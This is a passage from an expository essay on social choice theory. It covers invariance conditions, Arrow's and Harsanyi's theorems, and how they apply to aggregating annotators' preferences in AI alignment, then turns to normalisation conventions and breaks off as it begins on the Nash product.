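The more changes an invariance condition permits, the less information a rule can use. The table tests rules on Ann's and Ben's original utilities, which were (3, 0) for option A and (1, 1) for option B. The sum favours A, while leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off person, favours B.

| Condition | Permitted change | A rule that survives | A rule that fails | How it fails |
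|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparability | A separate increasing function for each person | Follow Ann | Leximin | Relabel Ben's 0 and 1 as 4 and 9. A is now (3, 4) and B is (1, 9), so leximin switches to A. |
| Cardinal non-comparability | aᵢ·u + bᵢ, with a separate unit and zero for each person | Follow Ann | Sum | Triple Ben's utilities. A is now (3, 0) and B is (1, 3), so the sum switches to B. |
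| Level comparability | The same increasing function for everyone | Leximin | Sum | Relabel everyone's 0, 1 and 3 as 0, 2 and 3. A is now (3, 0) and B is (2, 2), so the sum switches to B. |
| Unit comparability | a·u + bᵢ, with a shared unit and separate zeros | Sum | Leximin | Add 5 to Ben's utilities. A is now (3, 5) and B is (1, 6), so leximin switches to A. |
| Full comparability | a·u + b, with a shared unit and a shared zero | Sum, leximin | Sum of square roots | Add 1 to everyone's utilities. B was ahead by 2 to 1.73, but A is now ahead by 3 to 2.83. |

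The sum survives the rescalings that unit comparability allows, because adding a constant to Ben's utilities raises every option's total equally and a shared multiplier scales every total by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Leximin survives those that level comparability allows, because applying the same order-preserving change to everyone's utilities leaves the worst-off person worst off. Ranking options by Ann's preferences alone survives every permitted rescaling, because none of them reverses her preferences.

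Adding up the square roots of people's utilities is a simple way to give priority to those who are worse off, because an extra unit of utility raises the square root less the more a person already has. This rule doesn't survive the rescalings allowed even under full comparability, where we can compare both levels and gains between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) show in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that whole families of rules that add up transformed utilities fail in the same way.

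### Arrow's theorem, and why intensity does not help

If utility is ordinal and cannot be compared between people, no social welfare functional satisfies Arrow's four conditions when there are at least three options. With two people, the proof is short once the problem is reduced to ranking pairs of utilities, with Ann's listed first and Ben's second. Ann prefers (3, 0) and Ben prefers (1, 1). If the rule sides with Ann here, it must also side with her in any other conflict, such as one where she prefers (51, 2) and Ben prefers (50, 90). Relabelling Ann's 3 and 1 as 51 and 50, and Ben's 0 and 1 as 2 and 90, turns the first conflict into the second without changing either person's ordering, so the rule must treat them the same way. Ann is therefore a dictator. By the same argument, Ben is a dictator if the rule sides with him in the first conflict.

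A tie isn't possible either. If (3, 0) tied with (1, 1), relabelling would make (4, 0.5) tie with (1, 1) too, and therefore with (3, 0). But Ann and Ben both get more utility from (4, 0.5) than from (3, 0), so that tie would violate the Pareto condition.

To say that Ann hardly cares about the choice between (51, 2) and (50, 90) while Ben cares a great deal, we have to compare their strengths of preference. Ordinal utility contains no information about strength of preference. Cardinal utility does, but Sen proved that replacing ordinal utility with cardinal utility doesn't remove the impossibility as long as comparisons between people are ruled out.

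Cardinal utility doesn't help because a statement about intensity compares two utility gaps, which requires at least three options. Ann's utilities might show that she cares twice as much about getting A instead of B as about getting B instead of C. But under independence, the rule can't use C's utilities when it ranks A and B. That leaves one gap for each person, and because the unit is arbitrary, the gap shows only which option the person prefers.

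Blackorby and Bossert prove this with simple algebra. Squaring Ann's utilities of 3 and 1 gives 9 and 1. Cardinal non-comparability doesn't directly permit squaring, because squaring isn't a positive affine transformation. But it does permit 4u − 3, which also turns 3 and 1 into 9 and 1. For any two utilities and any increasing function, some straight line has the same effect on those two values. Only a third value would show the difference, since squaring turns 2 into 4 and 4u − 3 turns it into 5. So a rule that satisfies independence and ignores each person's unit and zero must also ignore everything else about cardinal utility.

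### Comparing gains leads to the sum

The impossibility disappears if gains and losses are comparable between people. In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that only ranking by the sum of utilities satisfies unit comparability together with independence, anonymity and strong Pareto. Anonymity requires the ranking to stay the same if people swap utility functions. Strong Pareto requires x to rank above y if somebody is better off under x and nobody is worse off.

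Their proof, which adapts an argument by the mathematician John Milnor, is easy to follow with two people. We start with two options that have equal totals, such as (7, 2) and (4, 5). By anonymity, (7, 2) is exactly as good as (2, 7), so we can compare (2, 7) with (4, 5). Unit comparability lets us move each person's zero, so we can subtract 2 from both of Ann's utilities and 5 from both of Ben's. The comparison becomes (0, 2) against (2, 0). These are the same numbers with the names swapped, so they tie, and the original options must tie too. The same steps work for any two options with equal totals. If the totals differ, as with (7, 3) and (4, 5), strong Pareto puts (7, 3) above (7, 2), which ties with (4, 5), so the option with the larger total is better.

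Anonymity gives everyone equal weight. Roberts notes that without it, the conditions also allow weighted sums, such as one that counts Ann's utilities twice. Anonymity is therefore reasonable only if the numbers already have a common unit. If Ann's utilities were in a unit three times the size of Ben's, treating their numbers as interchangeable would not give them equal weight.

The theorem isn't much of an argument against someone who cares about how utility is distributed. They would object to the step from (2, 7) and (4, 5) to (0, 2) and (2, 0), because it erases the difference between a lowest utility of 2 and a lowest utility of 4. That step is legitimate only if levels can't be compared or comparing them is pointless. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the sum's lack of concern for distribution is built into the invariance condition. Still, some ways of comparing people let us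 compare their gains but not their levels. Edgeworth's noticeable steps, for example, provide a common unit but don't show who is better off to start with.

### Comparing levels leads to leximin

If we can tell who is better off but not by how much, leximin replaces the sum of utilities. To prove this, d'Aspremont and Gevers kept independence, anonymity and strong Pareto, replaced unit comparability with level comparability, and added two conditions. Separability requires the ranking to ignore the utility levels of people who are indifferent between all the options. Minimal equity only excludes leximax, which mirrors leximin by giving priority to the best off.

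With two people, it is easy to see why leximin follows. Suppose the choice is between (9, 1) and (5, 2), so Ben is worse off than Ann either way. Moving from the first to the second loses Ann 4 and gains Ben 1, but these sizes mean nothing here, because a shared relabelling can turn 1, 2, 5 and 9 into any other four numbers in the same order. With 1, 50, 51 and 52, for example, Ben gains 49 and Ann loses 1. The rule has to give the same answer in both cases, so it must either always side with the worse-off person in conflicts of this kind or always side with the better-off person. Minimal equity excludes always siding with the better off.

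If a million people would each be far better off under x, but the worst-off person would be very slightly better off under y, leximin picks y. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare this to Arrow's dictatorship, except that the dictator is a position in society instead of a named person. The position needn't be the bottom one unless an equity condition is added. Roberts explains that with anonymity but no such condition, level comparability also allows rules based on other positions, such as ranking options by the median person's utility.

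The theorem gives no extra reason to give the worst off this much priority, though some people find doing so attractive. The worst-off person's small loss outweighs a million large gains because the invariance condition prevents the rule from taking the size of the loss into account.

### When both levels and gains are comparable

It's hard to see why someone who could compare gains between people should be unable to compare levels, or the reverse. d'Aspremont and Gevers thought that once comparisons between people were allowed, full comparability was the only natural assumption, but they left open which rules would still be possible under it. Robert Deschamps and Gevers answered that question in 1978. As Blackorby and Bossert report the result, with at least three people, any rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and minimal equity is either leximin or one that agrees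 with the sum whenever the totals differ. If we also require that small changes in utility never cause jumps in the ranking, only the sum is left.

Without separability, a rule can give people weights that depend on their position, for example 3 for the worst off, 2 for the next and 1 for the best off. Suppose that Ann and Ben face a choice between (10, 10) and (6, 17), and that a third person, Cal, has the same utility either way. If Cal's utility is 0, the weighted totals are 30 and 29, so the rule picks (10, 10). If it's 20, the totals are 70 and 72, so the rule picks (6, 17). Cal's utility therefore decides a choice that doesn't affect him. Whether that is a fault depends on whether fairness between Ann and Ben should take account of how they stand compared with everyone else.

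Roberts shows that full comparability is restrictive even without separability. Suppose a society of two people regards (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Halving or doubling every distance from 10 is a permitted change of unit and zero. It leaves (10, 10) unchanged and turns (8, 14) into (9, 12) or (6, 18), so the society must regard all four options as equally good. If it accepts a loss of 1 to the worse-off person in return for a gain of 2 to the other, it must also accept a loss of 4 in return for a gain of 8. It can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows, or treat abject poverty differently from slightly reduced comfort.

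A rule that did these things would need a fixed reference point, such as a meaningful zero. If everyone shared such a zero and only the common unit were arbitrary, the sum of square roots would survive. For example, multiplying everyone's utilities by 4 would double every square root and leave the ranking of the totals unchanged.

### Dropping independence instead

Arrow and Sen both took the impossibility to show that social choice requires interpersonal comparisons. But a rule can also escape by violating independence. The best-known example is the Borda rule, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. For each person, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the most points wins. Dividing someone's points by the number of rivals gives the chance that they prefer the option to a randomly drawn rival. (The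 rule returns in a later section, because training one reward model on many annotators' pooled choices can amount to using it.)

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann prefers A to B to C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben prefers B to A to C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ann, after moving C above B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| New total | **3** | 2 | 1 |

At first A and B tie. Then Ann changes her mind about C, and A beats B, although neither she nor Ben has changed their mind about A and B. This violates independence, but the Borda rule meets all the other conditions. It meets ordinal non-comparability because changing someone's utilities without changing their order doesn't alter how many options lie below each one. Scaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them escapes Sen's version of the impossibility in the same way, since the scaling cancels out changes of unit and zero.

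Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, accepts that these rules refute the old claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare levels or gains, but he argues that they make another kind of comparison. In the second half of the example, A is two places above B for Ann, and B is one place above A for Ben. The rule favours A because it gives Ann's two places more weight than Ben's one. Range scaling similarly compares where each option lies between a person's worst and best. These quantities are the same on every permitted scale, so comparing them needs no assumption about how Ann's unit relates to Ben's.

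Baccelli supports this with a formal argument. If a rule used Borda points but did not compare Ann's points with Ben's, relabelling each person's points separately would have to leave the ranking unchanged. The points for A and B would then show only which of the two each person prefers. Arrow's original rules could use only that information, so the impossibility would return. He concludes that any rule satisfying the Pareto condition without a dictator must compare either people's welfare or some other data about them.

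Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had already considered a broad claim of this kind, that social choice requires interpersonal comparisons of *something*, and thought it "may not be very profound". They wrote that even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli's version is more informative, because the ban on dictators already excludes comparing mere names. But it doesn't show that comparing places in a ranking is a good way to compare people. Hausman's point that anyone can split an option into several applies here too. If C becomes two nearly identical options that Ann ranks between A and B, her preference for A over B gains a point without becoming any stronger. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) likewise doubt that comparisons built from a voting procedure are adequate for judging social outcomes.

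Roberts offers a better defence of the Borda rule by treating it as an estimate of total utility. Someone who wants to maximise total utility but knows only people's rankings has no reason to expect one step between neighbouring options to be larger than another. It is then reasonable to guess that every step is the same size, and the Borda rule adds up these guesses. This defence depends on knowing nothing more about the sizes of the steps. In Pearce's kindergarten, equal steps become a bad guess once someone learns that one of the children needs treatment for a fatal illness.

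A rule that satisfies independence can still depend on other options, because the utility numbers themselves do. Suppose Ann gains more from having A instead of B than Ben loses, and Ben loses more than Cal does. The sum favours B if the gain and the two losses are 5, 4 and 3, but A if they are 9, 4 and 3, so knowing only their order isn't enough. To add Ben's and Cal's losses, we need something like a further option that would raise Ben's utility by exactly as much as Cal would lose. Roberts proves that if a rule could use only the order of gains and losses between the two options themselves, it would have to give equal weight to two people and ignore everyone else. The sum passes the usual test of independence because the comparisons with other options are made earlier, when someone assigns the numbers. For example, the traveller's utility for Bangkok depended on lotteries between Amsterdam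 and Cardiff.

### Does an arbitrary scale require an invariant rule?

All these theorems assume that if a change of scale is arbitrary, the rule must give the same ranking before and after it. Morreau and Weymark question that assumption. They agree that expressing the same facts in other units should never change a ranking. But in Sen's framework, a rule that ignores a change of units must also ignore any real change that has the same effect on the numbers. Sen pointed this out in 1977 but didn't propose a remedy.

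They illustrate the problem with a rule that maximises the sum of utilities if everyone reaches an acceptable minimum, and otherwise favours the worst off. Suppose the minimum is 25 and, as in their earlier example, utilities are (40, 70) under one option and (50, 50) under another. Everyone reaches the minimum, so the rule picks the first option by 110 to 100. If everyone's well-being halves, someone falls to 20 under the first option, so the rule picks the second. Halving the unit then restores the original numbers but raises the minimum to 50, so the rule still picks the second option. Changing only the units never changes the rule's choice, but Sen's framework excludes the rule because it can rank options differently for the same utility numbers.

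If the rule takes account of the scales, as they propose, we can choose for one set of scales any ranking that meets the other conditions. Invariance then only determines how to translate that ranking into other scales, so we are no longer forced to use the sum, leximin or a dictator. This also resolves the earlier puzzle about Ben's tripled utilities, because the rule can still favour A if only his unit changed and switch to B if his utilities really tripled.

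The philosopher Jacob Nebel thinks the standard constraints rest on a simple mistake. In *Utils and Shmutils*, he argues that a rule for combining well-being should apply to quantities such as 2 utils, not to bare numbers such as 2. Similarly, a speed limit of 50 would be arbitrary without a unit, but a limit of 50 kilometres per hour is definite. Converting the limit to miles per hour doesn't change who is breaking the law, but doubling every car's actual speed does.

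Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, objects that Morreau and Weymark don't explain clearly enough what gives a scale of well-being its meaning. They compare utilities to school grades, but grades come with written criteria and utilities don't. He replaces utilities with the degrees of well-being they are supposed to represent, and argues that the invariance conditions don't follow from limits on what we can measure or compare. He also cites Isaac Levi's warning that using a rule that ignores a comparison doesn't commit anyone to thinking the comparison impossible. For example, a utilitarian can believe that Ann is better off than Ben but think this irrelevant to who should get the next benefit. Nebel grants that satisfying the invariance conditions makes a theory preferable, other things being equal, but he thinks people can reasonably reject the conditions.

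This challenge is most convincing when well-being is comparable between people. It then removes a bad argument against minimum standards and against giving priority to the worse off, neither of which depends on the choice of units. It achieves much less when well-being isn't comparable. Morreau and Weymark's framework still permits a non-dictatorial rule, such as adding Ann's utilities on one particular scale to Ben's on another. But someone has to decide that one unit on her scale counts as much as one unit on his, and if their well-being isn't comparable, no fact about either of them supports that weighting over any other.

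## What Harsanyi's theorem proves about adding utilities

d'Aspremont and Gevers derived the sum of utilities from the assumption that gains are comparable between people. Twenty-two years earlier, Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, had derived a weighted sum without stating any such assumption. He took one group of people with fixed preferences and asked what follows if they and society all rank lotteries consistently. Economists, and more recently AI researchers, cite his aggregation theorem as a reason to maximise total or average utility.

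### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that society's preferences do too. "Society" here can mean a planner or a moral observer. It also assumes Pareto indifference, which for lotteries means that society is indifferent between two of them whenever everyone is. Now choose any expected utility function uᵢ for each person and any such function U for society. Harsanyi's conclusion is that there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that

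U = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The proof uses the fact that a lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose three outcomes give Ann and Ben utilities of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and society's utilities for them are 0, 2 and 3. A lottery with a 0.3 chance of the first, 0.5 of the second and 0.2 of the third has an expected utility of 0.5 for Ann, 0.2 for Ben and 2·0.5 + 3·0.2 = 1.6 for society. By Pareto indifference, every other option that gives Ann 0.5 and Ben 0.2 must also have a social utility of 1.6. The same reasoning applies to other probabilities, so society's utility is twice Ann's plus three times Ben's for any option that gives Ann and Ben the same utilities as some lottery over these three outcomes.

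No lottery over those three outcomes gives both people a utility of 1. But an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0) gives them expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5), the same as an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Society's utility for the second lottery is 2.5, so its utility for (1, 1) must be 5, which again equals 2·1 + 3·1. Similar mixtures extend the formula to every other option. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired.

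Pareto indifference alone allows weights to be zero or negative. A society that gave Ben a weight of −1 would try to frustrate his preferences, but it would still be indifferent whenever everyone was. If society's preferences over lotteries satisfy strong Pareto, some set of positive weights represents them (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). Other weights may represent them too. For example, if Ann and Ben have identical utilities, weights of 3 and −1 give the same ranking as 1 and 1. For given utility functions, the weights are unique only if nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of other people's plus a constant.

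The Pareto conditions don't have to hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) relaxes them by ε and proves that society's utility function stays within ε/2 of some weighted sum of individual utilities.

### What the premises exclude

Together, the premises exclude any concern for equality that a weighted sum can't express. For example, two lotteries might both depend on a coin toss. In one, heads gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, and tails gives Ben 1 and Ann 0. In the other, heads gives both of them 1 and tails gives both of them 0. Each person has an expected utility of 0.5 either way, so Pareto indifference requires society to be indifferent between the lotteries. But the first lottery is certain to leave one of them worse off than the other, so people who value equal outcomes have a reason to prefer the second, and therefore to reject Pareto indifference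 when there is risk.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the independence axiom to society. If giving an indivisible item to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, the axiom implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was fairer, because it gives Ben a chance.

### The weights depend on the units

Suppose society's utility is Ann's plus Ben's. If we double all of Ann's utilities and halve her weight, every option has the same social utility as before. Ann's, Ben's and society's preferences are unchanged, but the weights are no longer equal. We can also make unequal weights equal. If Ann's weight is 2 and Ben's is 3, we can double Ann's utilities, triple Ben's, and set both weights to 1, so that society maximises a plain sum.

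Society can therefore pick either option in the earlier choice between A, with utilities of (3, 0), and B, with (1, 1), and still maximise the sum of utilities on some scale. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this point about economists who evaluate policies by averaging utilities across a population. Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with that practice, but it can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utilities is already meaningful.

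Caradonna and Raines explain the freedom to choose weights as a choice of common unit. Suppose Ann's utilities for winning £0, £50 and £100 are 0, 0.75 and 1, and Ben's are 0, 0.25 and 1. Moving one percentage point of probability from £0 to £100 raises both their utilities by 0.01. If we assume this change matters equally to both, they get equal weights. Moving the same probability from £0 to £50 raises Ann's utility by 0.0075 and Ben's by 0.0025. If we instead assume this second change matters equally to both, Ben gets three times Ann's weight. Both people welcome both changes, and their preferences don't determine which one to use as the unit.

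### Sen and Weymark's objection

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, society wouldn't necessarily be adding up welfare. Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorems contain "no independent concept of individual utilities". An expected utility function represents how someone ranks lotteries, whereas classical utilitarians such as Bentham and Edgeworth wanted to add up how well people's lives go. If we could measure welfare directly, and everyone were cautious, so that each person's expected utility function was the square root of their welfare, then Harsanyi's weighted sum would add the square roots of people's welfare rather than their welfare.

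| | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 100 | 0 | **100** | 10 |
| Option Y | 36 | 36 | 72 | **12** |

A society that adds expected utilities picks Y. It satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, but it gives priority to people with less welfare. Classical utilitarians don't give them priority, so they would pick X.

The economist John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms describe only an ordering of lotteries, and representing that ordering by an expected value is convenient but not required. If a person's expected utility for a lottery is u, the number e^u ranks all lotteries in the same order. Replacing each person's u with e^u turns the formula for society's ranking from a sum into a product. For A and B, the sums are 3 and 2 and the products are e³ and e², so A ranks higher either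 way. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, Weymark concluded that whether the formula is linear has no ethical significance.

### Does expected utility measure welfare?

Harsanyi believed that expected utility functions measure how much outcomes matter to people, and that choices under risk are a way to find this out. The axioms don't imply this, as Luce and Raiffa warned in 1957. Someone might turn down an even bet because the better prize is worth only slightly more to them than a safe alternative, or because they dislike taking risks. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, adds that the experimental evidence is mostly against Harsanyi, since expected utilities tend not to match strengths of preference measured in other ways.

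Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi without assuming that welfare matches expected utility. They start with a classical utilitarian who has an independent measure of welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They then assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's premises. From this they prove that, if people's welfare can vary independently enough, each person's welfare must be one of that person's expected utility functions.

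For example, in the cautious society, welfare levels of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (50, 50) all total 100, so a utilitarian regards them as equally good. But by Harsanyi's theorem, anyone who meets the premises in that society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the square roots of people's welfare. The first two outcomes tie only if the weights are equal. With a weight of 1 each, those two score 10 and the third scores about 14.1, so the three can't all tie. A utilitarian can therefore meet the premises only if people's expected utilities are positive affine transformations of their welfare. Anyone else who meets the premises must then also maximise a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin admit is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

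This answers Sen only if utilitarians ought to accept the premises. In the cautious society, Ann finds a certain welfare of 25 as good as an even chance of 100 or 0. A utilitarian who maximises expected welfare would prefer the gamble, because its expected welfare is 50, even if it affected nobody but Ann. This preference would violate Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin see no utilitarian theorist who would defend such a position. But someone who thinks that welfare consists of feelings, rather than of getting what one prefers, has a reason to overrule Ann's attitude to risks in her own life, though doing so does seem high-handed.

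Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, denies that Harsanyi had to match an independent measure. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" and "happiness" didn't refer to one precise scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to make them precise with expected utility. On her account the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup". Her argument is persuasive for Bentham and Mill, who left the scale vague, but less so for Edgeworth, who had proposed counting noticeable increments of pleasure. Greaves defends only the scale of a single person's well-being, and sets aside how to compare different people's scales.

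### Where the comparison enters

Sen also complained that Harsanyi's weights depend on the particular utility functions being added. Harsanyi considered only one list of preferences, and his theorem doesn't connect the weights for that list to the weights for any other. This makes it impossible even to state anonymity, which compares the rankings before and after people swap utility functions.

Mongin therefore proved a version in Sen's framework, where a rule must give a ranking for every possible list of expected utility functions. If the rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and Pareto indifference, and its rankings satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it ranks by a weighted sum of utilities, with the same weights for every list. If the rule also satisfies anonymity, all the weights are equal.

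This repairs the logical gap, but the rule now depends on the units, so tripling Ben's utilities triples his influence. Mongin shows that this comes from applying the independence axiom to society, which is equivalent to assuming unit comparability once society's ranking depends only on people's utilities. For example, mixing each of (7, 2) and (4, 5) half and half with (10, 0) gives (8.5, 1) and (7, 2.5). This halves both people's gaps and moves each person's zero by a different amount. Under either the axiom or unit comparability, such a change can't affect the ranking. Mongin also proves that Sen's impossibility result still holds when every list consists of expected utility functions.

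The philosopher John Broome found an assumption about comparison in Harsanyi's original premises too. A society that can rank every pair of lotteries must already have some way of weighing Ann's gains against Ben's losses. Mongin agrees, though he doubts that the assumption belongs to any single premise. The theorem determines the form that the weighing must take. Someone who accepts the premises can't consistently support maximin, for instance, but can give Ben any positive weight.

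### The theorem in AI alignment

Developers who train one language model for many users must decide whose preferences it should satisfy, and to what extent. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) aim for the population's average utility and cite Harsanyi to justify it. In their summary of the theorem, one condition is that society's preferences "treat users symmetrically", and the only rule that meets all the conditions is the sum of individual utilities. But symmetry is an extra premise, and it amounts to equal treatment only if everyone's utilities are already in the same unit.

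The Bradley–Terry model gives their utilities a unit by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Suppose Ann picks response y over y′ 88 per cent of the time, and Ben picks y′ over y 73 per cent of the time. The model gives Ann a gap of 2 and Ben a gap of 1, so the average favours y. But if Ben's judgments are three times as noisy as Ann's, his gap is 3 on her scale and the average favours y′, a result that is also compatible with Harsanyi's theorem.

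Another mismatch is that the theorem concerns utilities that represent preferences over lotteries, while Aouad and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that theirs are for outcomes that are certain. Lotteries are relevant here because a language model's policy is itself a lottery over responses. Researchers could test whether the mismatch matters by asking annotators to choose between a mediocre response for certain and a gamble between a good one and a bad one. If these choices implied different utilities from the annotators' ordinary comparisons, the theorem would support adding only the utilities implied by the gambles.

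Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use the theorem more cautiously. They cite it only to justify using weighted sums, and let the designer choose the weights. That is close to what Harsanyi proved. But they too obtain utilities from the Bradley–Terry model and then average them over a model's random responses, which assumes that these utilities also describe how people judge lotteries.

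*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) supports weighted sums with an argument that doesn't need lotteries. The paper proves that, under weak technical conditions, a rule for combining rewards gives the same ranking for all the reward functions that fit the choice data only if it is a weighted sum plus a constant. This argument suits the data developers have better than Harsanyi's theorem does, but the unit of reward still comes from the assumption about noise. If each annotator's noise level were also unknown, the data would fit rewards rescaled separately for each person, and the only weighted sums that still gave the same ranking would be those that put all the weight on one annotator.

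*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* avoids needing a common scale by averaging choice probabilities instead of utilities. If Ann picks y 88 per cent of the time and Ben picks it 27 per cent of the time, then with equal weights society picks it 57.5 per cent of the time, whatever the units of their utilities. Someone still has to choose the weights, and a person who always picks y because it is slightly better written counts as much as a person who always picks it because the alternative would give them dangerous medical advice.

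## Fixing the scale by convention

None of the theorems so far determines how much to multiply one person's utilities by before adding them to another's. A group that still has to decide can adopt a normalisation, a convention that fixes the unit, and sometimes the zero, of each person's utility function. One convention gives every function the same range, and another gives every function the same variance. A third, the Nash product, multiplies people's gains over a reference outcome instead of adding utilities, so it needs no common unit. The three can lead to different choices even with two people and five options.

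| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's utility | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Q's utility | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal range, total | 1 | **1.1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal variance, total | **0.64** | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.29 | −1.95 |
| Nash product | 0 | 0.1 | **0.25** | 0 | 0 |

P wants A and gets little from B. Q wants B or D and gets nothing from A. C is halfway up both scales, and A, B and C each win under one of the conventions.

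### Equal range

Equal range replaces each person's utility function uᵢ with

sᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are that person's lowest and highest utilities, and then adds up the results. P's and Q's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so the formula leaves them alone and B wins with 1.1.

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gives the best-known axiomatic defence of equal range. For preferences over lotteries, it shows that equal range is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. The main weakening drops the part of independence of irrelevant alternatives that makes society's ranking insensitive to how strongly people prefer one option to another. The paper starts from Arrow's own remark that comparisons between people based only on their preferences must violate independence. Baccelli shows that the violation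 can be small. Under equal range, the ranking of two options depends only on everyone's utilities for those two and on the distance between each person's highest and lowest utility.

Equal range can also be derived from Harsanyi's theorem, which leaves the weights open, by adding one assumption. Suppose a change of lottery moves one percentage point of probability from Ann's worst outcome to her best, moves one point from Ben's best outcome to his worst, and affects nobody else. If society is indifferent to every such trade, Ann and Ben must have equal weights once both scales run from 0 to 1. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises but rejects equal range therefore has to say whose percentage point should count for more.

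A planner who rescales everyone's utilities to an equal range doesn't have to add them. Baccelli points out that the planner could instead maximise the lowest utility, which in the example would favour C.

### Equal variance

Sen objected in 1970 that equal range is no fairer than other conventions that treat everyone alike. For instance, one could set each person's worst option to 0 and scale their utilities to add up to 1. That would divide P's utilities by 1.6 and Q's by 2.5, and A would win. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli later asked why anyone should equalise the distance from worst to best instead of the distance from average to best.

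Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) reply in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that some conventions are better than others at giving everyone "equal say". They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to weight each theory by how likely it is to be right. Each theory has its own scale for rating options, so this person has the same problem as someone adding up different people's utilities.

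They reject Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives because these give unequal influence to theories that are mirror images of each other. Turning a theory on which most options are good and a few are dreadful upside down gives one on which most are bad and a few are wonderful, and the two should have equal influence. But fixing the distance from average to best magnifies the first theory, whose average is close to its best, and fixing the distance from worst to average magnifies the second, whose average is close to its worst.

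Equal range treats mirror images alike, but it favours theories that put nearly everything at one extreme or the other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. Under equal range, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her confidence in absolutism is only 0.000001 per cent.

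Equal variance replaces uᵢ with

zᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ is the average of the person's utilities over all the options and σᵢ is their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Most of Q's utilities are at the extremes, so Q's standard deviation is 0.447. P's are mostly near the bottom, with a standard deviation of 0.387. Choosing A over B gains P 0.9, or 2.33 standard deviations, and costs Q 1, or 2.24 standard deviations. A therefore wins.

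Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two arguments for measuring spread this way. The first is geometric. With two options, a utility function is a point on a plane, and the functions of people who are indifferent lie along the diagonal. Someone on the diagonal has no influence on the total, and influence grows with distance from it. For any number of options, the straight-line distance to the nearest indifferent function is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving everyone an equal distance gives everyone an equal variance.

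This argument depends on the choice of distance. If the distance between two functions is the largest gap between them on any single option, the same reasoning leads to equalising their ranges, and if it is the sum of the gaps over all options, to equalising their average deviation from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that it isn't obviously the right one.

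Their second argument comes from the theory of voting power. Suppose nobody knows yet how the total will turn out, and one person's weight increases very slightly. The chance that this reverses the choice between two options is proportional to the gap between that person's utilities for them. The benefit to the person if it does is the same gap, so the expected benefit is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so the argument supports equalising variance. If only the chance of changing the outcome matters, it instead supports equalising the average size of the gap. The benefit has no unit until the scales are fixed, so they require it to be measured with the same normalisation used to make the choice. They tentatively favour equal variance because both arguments support it in what they consider their most natural form.

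### The Nash product

The Nash product ranks each option x by

(u₁(x) − u₁(r)) × (u₂(x) − u₂(r)) × … × (uₙ(x) − uₙ(r)),

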